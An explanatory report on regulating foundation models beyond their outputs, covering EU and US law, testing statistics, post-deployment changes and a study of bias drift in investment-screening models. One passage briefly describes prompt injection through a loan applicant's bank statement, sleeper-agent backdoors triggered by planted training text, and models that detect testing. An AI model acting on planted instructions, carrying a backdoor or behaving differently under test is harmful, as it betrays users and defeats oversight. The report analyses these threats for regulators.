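# Regulating Foundation Models Beyond Their Outputs: Permissions, Reversibility, Audits and Legitimacy

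## What is being regulated, and with which instruments?

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on a broad body of data and that other people can adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The term in European Union law, "general-purpose AI model", means much the same thing. Most legal rules about these models concern what they produce. For example, a rule may ban generating certain images or require labels on generated ones. Regulators can also address what a model has permission to do, whether anyone can undo its release and its actions, whether outsiders can check it, and the legitimacy of whoever makes and enforces the rules. Both kinds of regulation are harder because nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at an output, and because its maker, its business customers and sometimes its users can change it after someone has approved it.

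### From the training run to the user

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less arbitrary values. To train a language model, a program usually feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. After enough repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and skill. The developer then trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. This further training is called fine-tuning, and people outside the company can often do it too.

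A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto computers and builds software around them. That software usually places a system prompt, which is a set of standing written instructions, ahead of each request. Filters, often smaller models themselves, may screen both the request and the answer. A model with tools, called an agent, can also write commands in an agreed format, such as a database query or a payment order. Ordinary software then executes the command and returns the result. Because that software controls whether a command is carried out, a company or a regulator can set limits there without changing the weights.

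How a provider (the organisation that develops a model and places it on the market) gives others access to the model largely determines who controls what. The two main options are to keep the weights on its own machines and offer access through an interface, either a website or a connection for other companies' software, or to publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight.

| Layer | What it is | Who controls it through an interface | Who controls it after a download |
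|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | The choice of data and the run that produces the weights | Provider | Provider, though anyone with a copy can train further |
| Weights | The learned numbers | Provider; customers can fine-tune where the provider offers it | Whoever holds the copy |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Provider and deployer, each for its own part | Whoever runs the copy |
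| Filters | Screening of requests and answers | Provider; the deployer can add its own | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove them |
| Tools and memory | Connections for taking actions, and stored notes | Mostly the deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Usage limits and abuse monitoring | Account rules, logs and suspensions | Provider | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone |

The deployer here is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or decisions. The model's configuration is everything in the table that shapes behaviour and that someone can change.

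Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe the result as distributed responsibility. An upstream developer cannot foresee every modification others will make, while a downstream developer has only partial knowledge of how the original model was developed and may have access to it only through an interface. There are many downstream developers. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

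This report uses the example throughout of a bank that handles personal loan applications with a provider's model, which it accesses through an interface. An applicant uploads payslips and bank statements, and the bank's software sends them to the model with a system prompt that sets out the bank's lending policy. The model reads the file and can use tools to query a credit bureau, ask the applicant for a missing document, record a decision, send the letter and release the money. The provider controls the weights and most of the filters. The bank controls its system prompt and the tools. The applicant controls none of these layers but supplies the documents that the model reads.

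### Opacity and reconfigurability

Suppose the bank turns an applicant down, and she asks why. She may run into two quite different obstacles.

Secrecy means that information exists but some people are not allowed to see it. The applicant cannot see the bank's system prompt, and the bank cannot see the provider's weights or training data. A contract, a court or a statute could give them access, but legislatures have so far required only partial disclosure. For instance, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the safety documents they must publish.

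Inscrutability means that inspecting a model does not explain its decisions. An engineer who examined every weight would find billions of numbers, but no written rule that the bank refuses applicants whose debts exceed a certain share of their income. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but they cannot fully explain why it refused this applicant. The model's own explanation is another output, which may not match the process that led to the refusal.

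Secrecy and inscrutability need different remedies. A disclosure order can end secrecy but does little about inscrutability, where the practical substitute for understanding the model is to test it on many cases. Publishing the weights often leaves the training data secret, and it does not make the weights easier to interpret.

Reconfigurability is how easily a provider, deployer or user can change a model's configuration, and therefore its behaviour, after someone has approved it. At the bank, the provider might replace the model behind a familiar product name, or a manager might rewrite the lending instructions. Such changes are cheap. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They also cite work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training.

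Opacity and reconfigurability make each other worse. Because nobody can read a model's future behaviour off its weights, approval has to rest largely on tests, and a test result describes only the configuration tested. If the bank later changes that configuration, an inspector can't readily see the change, as they could see a missing girder in a bridge.

### Output rules and four other objects

An output rule is a legal requirement about what a model may or must produce. For the bank, it might forbid refusals that discriminate by sex, or require every refusal letter to give reasons.

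The newest European example is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was adopted in July 2026 and applies from 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended for that purpose. It also breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The rule starts from an output but leads a regulator to the layers behind it. The preamble lists possible safeguards from nearly every row of the table above: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, careful prompt design, filters, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. It also accepts that what a provider can reasonably do about a circumvented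 safeguard depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

The other four objects of regulation are less familiar.

A permission authorises someone to release or use a model, or authorises the model itself to take a kind of action. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may operate one of the biggest models in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The penalty is $1,000 a day. This is a light form of permission, since the statement covers little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts. Permissions can also be much narrower. For example, the bank could let its model ask for a missing payslip but not pay out a loan.

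Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo a release, a change or an action. A provider can switch off a model that it serves through an interface, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Actions also vary in reversibility. The bank can correct a wrong entry in its records in a minute, but an applicant who lost a house because of a wrongful refusal will probably not get that house later.

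Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check claims about a model or its provider. Every year from 2028, for example, the Illinois statute requires large developers to give an independent auditor the unredacted versions of safety documents that the public sees only in redacted form.

The last of these is institutional legitimacy, a body's standing to make and enforce binding decisions. It depends on the body's mandate, its procedure and whom it answers to. Illinois settled one question of legitimacy when it reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, removing that power from its cities and counties. A technically sound decision can still lack legitimacy, for example if a provider alone decides which loan applicants its model should favour.

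### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, separates AI systems from general-purpose AI models. An AI system is the finished application, such as the bank's loan handler, and its duties depend on how it is used. The Act bans some practices outright, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and imposes transparency duties on others, such as requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. A general-purpose model is the component underneath, and its duties depend on the model's own characteristics, whoever uses it.

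The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises guidelines that give a working test for a general-purpose AI model. Its training must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it must be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they will guide the Commission's enforcement. All providers of these models must document them for authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for free and open-source releases. Providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. Article 51 of the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.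 The guidelines also address when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

The July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, which also banned sexual deepfakes, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

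The National Law Review reported that credit assessment is among the stand-alone uses, so the high-risk rules will not apply to an EU bank's loan system until December 2027. The provider of the model behind that system is already subject to the rules for models. The bank and the provider would also deal with different enforcers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly and can demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, while national authorities oversee other AI systems.

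### The American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating developers of the largest models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats them as three versions of one template. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 while objecting that its duties were not specific enough, and the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

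All three laws define coverage the same way. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the European figure for a general-purpose model. A frontier developer is anyone who trains one, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold in 2026, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm also reads the laws as covering any developer whose models users in the three states can access, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

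The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. If a bank used a model that wrongly refused ten thousand loans, the harm would fall outside this definition. The laws would also place duties only on the model's provider, because the bank has not trained a frontier model.

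Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries to the state of the risks from their internal use of their models. The laws share these requirements but differ slightly in others.

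| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement as a condition of operating | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
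| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Source | National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) | New York State Senate's *S. 8828* | Illinois General Assembly |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) mentions a delay to 2028 only for the audits, but the Illinois statute gives the same date for the framework.

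DLA Piper also observes that the three laws focus on transparency and reporting and place few substantive limits on building or releasing a model. Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

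## Are rules about outputs enough on their own?

To block a model before release, as the Senate draft would allow, officials have to predict what the model will do. An output rule doesn't require them to predict this, because it holds someone responsible after a forbidden result appears. This approach has advantages, and most of its difficulties begin when a regulator has to decide whether a model complies.

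### The case for output rules

Output rules address the harm directly. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude suffers the same injury whether the image came from a large or small model, through an interface or from downloaded weights, so a rule about the image covers all these cases. The rule also still applies when a provider swaps one model for another.

Outsiders can check compliance without seeing the weights, the system prompt or any company documents. Around the time the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes took effect, researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular "nudification" websites, which offer to undress people in photographs. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), they uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment.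 The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. The ban does not cover pictures of a woman who does not exist, but a site that checks nothing will presumably treat a real photograph the same way.

Output rules also let engineers choose their own methods. The AI Act, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way that makes them detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but the provision prescribes no particular watermark. A grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, and a large company that ignores the duty risks a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated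 publications on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that regulating how engineers build a model, instead of regulating its outputs, would work badly. Models differ in architecture, training and data, small changes in any of these can alter behaviour unpredictably, and training can be so complex that nobody could produce exactly the same model twice. A rule that dictated the wording of system prompts might have similar problems.

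But easy detection does not guarantee enforcement. Nine of the ten nudification sites were still online when the ban began. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, and that the only site that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Her complaint is about enforcement, and she made it very soon after the ban began. Any other kind of rule would also need an enforcer who could reach the sites' operators.

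### What a clean test shows

One image of a person digitally undressed by a site can show that the site's safeguards fail, but showing that safeguards work is much harder. Mantzarlis (2026) warned in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nobody can verify nudification sites' safeguards. Part of the difficulty is statistical and would remain even if every site cooperated.

Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction p of requests, where a failure is any output that the rule forbids. A tester tries n requests, chosen independently and at random from the kind the model will really receive. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean sweep became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent, the limit is the value of p for which

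(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
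| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 10,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million uses, and lowering the bound to one failure would take three times as many tests as there are uses.

How much this matters depends on the harm. If the bank runs 3,000 clean test applications and then handles 200,000 real ones a year, the bound allows up to 200 mistakes a year. The bank and its regulator might reasonably accept that, since loan officers make mistakes too and an applicant can ask for a second look, but they would not accept the same rate for sexual images of children.

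Some forbidden results do not show up in any single output. A single refusal letter does not reveal discrimination by sex, so a tester has to compare refusal rates between men and women. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between refusal rates of 20 and 22 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 6,500 applications from each group.

### Why real use is worse than the test

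The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true in practice.

Testers often produce thousands of requests by varying a few templates. If a model handles one version of a template correctly, it will probably handle the others too. A tester may therefore learn little more from 10,000 variations on 100 templates than from 100 tests, and the correct bound on the failure rate would then be closer to 3 per cent than to 0.03 per cent.

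A mismatch between the tests and real use can be a bigger problem. Suppose that the bank's model misreads half of all payslips from people with several part-time jobs. These people make up 1 per cent of real applicants, but the bank built its test set from past customers, none of whom had such payslips. The model passes all 10,000 tests. Its real failure rate is 0.5 per cent, about seventeen times the supposed upper bound, and another million tests from the same set would not reveal it.

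Some people also look for failures on purpose. Coglianese and Crum point out that users can change a model's behaviour through wording alone, and a few clever prompts can sometimes get round its safeguards. Once someone publishes such a prompt, thousands of others can copy it, so a request too rare to turn up in testing becomes common. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe two further attacks that ordinary tests would probably miss. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text during a task that tricks it into acting against its user's wishes. A loan applicant could try this by hiding instructions in a bank statement. In a sleeper-agent attack, someone plants malicious text in the training data so that the model malfunctions only when its input contains a particular trigger. A random sample of requests would almost never include that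 trigger. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence.

Testers can respond by searching for failures instead of sampling at random. This usually finds problems sooner, but testers can no longer use the results to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

The EU's deepfake ban partly addresses this problem by requiring reasonable safeguards, which must take into account workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Its preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

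### One model with many functions

An output rule also has to define a bad output. If a model has a single job, such as spotting tumours in scans, a regulator can set an acceptable error rate. Coglianese and Crum compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot foresee every use. They cite a study that sorted people's uses of language models into at least a hundred categories. Each use brings its own risks. A performance standard, which sets a measurable result and leaves the method open, works only if the regulator can specify and measure the problem in advance.

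In one of the paper's examples, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A standard for that job might count wrong dishes. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone, and a count of wrong dishes would not measure that danger. The harm an output does also depends on who receives it. An experienced lawyer should notice when a model has invented a court case, but a prisoner without a lawyer probably won't, so the same error is far more harmful to the prisoner.

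Even the ban on sexual deepfakes, which targets one of the clearest harms, needs exceptions for particular uses. An explicit image is lawful if the person shown has freely consented, which nobody can tell from the image alone. The preamble also allows for medical uses, such as anatomical simulations, and for police and testers who have lawful reasons to generate otherwise illegal material.

This argument is much weaker against a standard for one application. Coglianese and Crum accept that a performance standard can suit a foundation model once a company has given it a narrow, well-defined task. The bank's lending decisions are such a task, because a regulator can define a wrongful refusal and look for it. Output standards therefore seem to fit deployed applications better than the models underneath them. They still need revising when an application takes on new tasks. For example, if the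 bank lets its loan handler advise applicants on their debts, a standard for lending decisions will not cover the advice.

A company can also learn to pass the test without doing much about the problem the test is meant to detect. The risk is greatest when a regulator publishes a fixed set of questions, and it applies equally to rules that only require a company to disclose its test scores.

### When the harm is an action

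Suppose the bank's model issues a command to pay £15,000 into an account. The command may look exactly like thousands of proper ones. A filter that checks only the command's text cannot detect whether the payment will do harm, because that depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the applicant owns the account, whether she signed the agreement, and whether an earlier command has already paid her.

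Harm can also build up over steps that are each acceptable. One credit check is routine, but forty in a week could damage an applicant's credit record. An agent can do harm by failing to act, such as by recording a refusal but never sending the letter that would have let the applicant appeal.

Output rules could cover an agent's commands if a legislature defined commands as outputs. But the rules would then have to refer to accounts, previous steps and the agent's authority, which would make them rules about what the agent has permission to do.

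Some risks are even harder to trace to a single output. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, one a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and the other a weaker model that has it. Together, the models could pose a danger that neither poses alone, and testing each separately would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer that guards a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, and another that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Rules about outputs would prevent neither the theft nor the sabotage, because both result from failures in how a company is run.

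### Rules that arrive after the harm

Legislators often write an output rule only after the output has hurt people. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* connects the EU's ban on these apps to a scandal in late 2025 over nudified images from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026, and it applied nine months later.

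Enforcement can also come late. Shortly before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament for *Targeted and Ignored*. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, and fake images of eight of these women were online. The EU rules then in force applied only after the harm and relied on victims to find and report the images. The strictest duties fell on the largest platforms, but most of the material was on small sites, often offshore. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, which limits how far an image spreads but takes effect only after someone has published it.

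Penalties, however, can deter people before they cause harm. The new ban applies when a provider puts a system on the market, before there is a victim, and the maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover gives a large company a strong reason to test its filters before launch. This argument is convincing for companies with assets and a reputation to protect, but weaker for an anonymous website abroad or a harm so large that no fine could match it.

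Legal liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, has a similar weakness. Coglianese and Crum think it may deter less because nobody can be sure what a court will decide. A victim may also struggle to prove whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the source of its training data, the business that adapted it or the person who used it.

### Regulating uses, models, companies and management

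To fill these gaps, a legislature has to attach duties to something besides outputs, which can be a use, a model or a company. Management-based regulation concerns what the law requires of those it covers, so a legislature can combine it with any of these choices.

| Approach | What brings someone under the rules | What it means for the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based | A particular use, such as deciding on credit | The bank has duties because it decides on loans |
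| Model-based | A property of the model, such as the computing used to train it | The provider has duties if its model passes the threshold |
| Entity-based | A property of the company, such as its research spending | The provider has duties that cover all its models and its security |
| Management-based | Any of the above | The bank, the provider or both must plan for risks, monitor them and keep records |

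Supporters of use-based regulation argue that it leaves developers free to experiment and places duties on people who know the context. A bank, for example, knows its lending policy and its customers, while the model's provider may not know that the model handles loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for models because they cover many more people. Their example is House Bill 1709, a Texas proposal that was under active consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to services or jobs. On their reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

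A narrower definition would remove that example, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such assessments might be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans. But it would not answer their other objection. If a model acquires a tendency to deceive during training, the bank receives a model that already has it and has little chance of detecting it.

Model-based regulation places obligations on a small number of developers and leaves everyone else free to use the models as they see fit. But it is hard to choose which models to cover. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on a training threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think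 that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also expect disputes over what to count, such as failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. A law could instead name dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that nobody has yet found a property of models that is a better proxy than training compute.

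They would rather regulate companies, for instance any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A medicine already on sale does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. They consider AI more like banking, and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Rules for a company can cover its security, its staff and its internal use of models. Such rules also avoid the question of when an altered model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision. The duties could range from simple disclosure to licences like those for nuclear power plants.

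Companies might try to stay below the threshold by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and with so few companies at the frontier, such attempts would be easy to spot. A greater worry is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. The California, New York and Illinois laws compromise between the two approaches by using thresholds for both training compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

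Because a company knows more about its own system than a regulator does, management-based regulation requires the company to identify its risks, adopt procedures to control them, monitor the results and record what it changes. Government inspectors or private auditors then check the plan and whether the company follows it. Coglianese and Crum consider this arguably the only approach that can handle the variety of foundation models. For the bank, it could mean listing the kinds of payslip that applicants send, testing the model on each kind, comparing refusal rates between groups every month and repeating the tests whenever the provider replaces the model. The regulator would not have to anticipate applicants with several part-time jobs, because the bank would have to look for such cases.

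The main objection is that this relies on the company's managers to keep making an effort. Coglianese and Crum warn that their effort may slacken when regulators stop paying attention, and that regulators will need money, technical tools and skilled staff to keep watch. A company can also follow a thorough plan and still harm people, so an output rule remains useful. If the law also forbids discriminatory refusals, the bank cannot excuse them by pointing to its plan, and a regulator can compare the plan with the decisions applicants receive.

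## What can change after deployment, and how much does behaviour shift?

A bank that promises to repeat its tests after every change to its model has to know when the model changes. It knows about its own changes but may never hear about some of the provider's. The effect of a known change on behaviour can also be hard to predict.

### Kinds of change, from shallow to deep

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 ways of adapting a trained model by six properties: what the technique changes, why someone uses it, what data it needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects, and what type of model it works on. Duration and extent are especially useful to a regulator, since they help to show what someone would have to test again and how easily anyone could reverse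 the change. In order of depth, the main changes to the bank's loan system would be these:

| Change | Who can make it | Would the bank notice? | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider and bank, each for its own part | Its own edits, yes; the provider's, usually not | A text file, if someone keeps the old versions |
| Filters and settings | Provider; the bank for its own filters and the settings open to it | Perhaps, if refusals rise or answers look different | Sometimes a line in the provider's release notes |
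| Tools and memory | Mostly the bank | New tools, yes; changes in the data they return, less easily | Software logs and the stored notes |
| Added modules | Provider; the bank where the provider allows it | Only its own | A separate file |
| Fine-tuning | Provider; the bank where the provider allows it | Only its own | New weights, plus the training data if someone keeps it |
| Replacement of the model | Provider | If the name changes or someone reads the announcement | A changelog or a retirement page |

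A system prompt and a user's message work the same way, since the model receives both as text, but the message lasts for one request, while the prompt stays until someone edits it. Afdideh and colleagues therefore class a production system prompt as "version-persistent" and treat every edit as a change to the system, even though the weights don't change.

Outsiders can rarely follow these system prompt edits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared companies in November 2025 and found that xAI regularly published the full prompts for Grok, while Anthropic published prompts for its Claude models and had committed to logging changes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their frontier systems. Anthropic's published updates did not apply to its programming interface, which a bank would use.

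Afdideh and colleagues leave filters out of their taxonomy because a filter does not alter the model, although they accept that changing a filter may matter to regulators. The distinction hardly matters to a loan applicant if her application fails because a new filter blocks payslips that mention a medical condition.

Some changes to tools and memory don't look like changes to an AI system. If the model looks up rules in the bank's lending handbook, a clerk who updates the handbook also changes the model's answers. Afdideh and colleagues group such document collections with system prompts. An agent's stored notes can also grow with every case, without anyone deciding to change anything.

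An added module changes a model's computation without changing its original weights. The most common kind is an adapter, a small set of weights trained for one task and attached to the model. Removing the adapter restores the original model. In activation steering, a less common method, engineers add chosen numbers to the model's intermediate results while it runs, which can push its answers in a particular direction. This takes almost no computing power, so a law based on how much computing a change needs might not cover it.

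Full fine-tuning rewrites the model's weights. Nobody can then remove only the unwanted changes, so the only reliable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the earlier weights. Planned changes are easier to test. A bank could schedule tests around a quarterly retraining, but an emergency patch may arrive before anyone has prepared a test. Afdideh and colleagues also put models that keep learning from a stream of new data in a separate category, because no test before launch can cover what such a model will later become.

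The most fundamental change is replacing the whole model. A bank that uses a provider's interface sends its requests to a model name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to.

### The same name, a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a fairness audit of a model served by a provider still describes that model a year later. It cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that the models had changed considerably in how they solved maths problems, handled sensitive questions and wrote code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. But another team later found that GPT-3.5's biases in managerial decisions had stayed largely consistent between an early and a late version. Neither team studied how such changes affect an audit that someone has already relied on.

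Facchini's experiment imitates an investment fund that uses a model to screen start-ups. Each request contained a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of its founder, and the model had to decide whether to invest and how many euros. The founder's name and pronouns signalled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The founder's university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). With three names for each combination of gender and origin, there were 216 profiles. Facchini sent each profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model and pitch.

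The first audit, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Exactly a year later, Facchini tried to repeat it. Google and Mistral had shut their models down, and the platform through which Facchini had reached DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under its old name. The second audit covered gpt-4.1, newer models from the four companies and one model from Anthropic. A third, on 18 and 19 October 2026, tested six models on the original pitch and five others, from logistics software to healthcare. The three audits used 248,400 requests in total.

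The clearest bias was in favour of founders from elite universities. Facchini does not claim that this is unfair, since an investor might have a reason for it, and uses it because it is large enough to track over time. The standard measure of its size is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the amounts:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

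In September 2025, gpt-4.1 offered elite founders €16,950 more on average than non-elite founders. The amounts had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so the standardised difference (d) was 0.47. A year later the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37, about four-fifths of its original value. Other effects changed more. In the first audit, founders with French names received more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but this advantage had disappeared by the second. The penalty for having studied at a Chinese university shrank by 60 per cent, and the penalty for a British one by 79 per cent.

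The prompts in the two audits were byte-for-byte identical, so the wording cannot explain the difference. Chance might explain it, because a model's answers to the same request vary. To test this, Facchini repeated the gpt-4.1 test five weeks after the second audit and found an elite premium of 0.38, almost the same as before. Most of the larger changes over the year were at least four times as large as the change over those five weeks.

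The statistical evidence for any single change is nevertheless fairly weak. The 5,400 answers came from only 36 founder names, and one odd name among the six French ones could distort the result for all French founders. When Facchini treated the names as the units of comparison, no individual effect had changed significantly after correction for testing nine at once. The nine effects taken together had changed significantly (p = 0.005), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the overall pattern shifted, but we can't be confident about which effects changed.

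### What the successors kept

When a provider withdraws a model, a bank that uses it will usually move to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each of the original four models with its successor. The table shows the extra amount that elite founders received, with refusals counted as zero and Cohen's d in brackets.

| Company | Model in September 2025 | Elite premium | Model in September 2026 | Elite premium |
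|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 | €16,950 (0.47) | gpt-5.6-sol | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash | €32,141 (0.42) | gemini-3.7-flash | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 (0.24) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411 | €24,084 (0.23) | mistral-large-2512 | €19,691 (0.51) |

The elite premium persisted through every replacement. It was positive in all sixteen runs on the original pitch, across all five providers, as was a smaller premium for women. In the third audit, Facchini found a significant elite premium in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini attributes this to companies training their models on similar data, which record investors' past preference for famous universities.

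Its size is harder to determine. Mistral's premium fell slightly in euros but more than doubled in d, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's premium rose in euros but fell in d. An auditor could truthfully report either change as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on the measure chosen.

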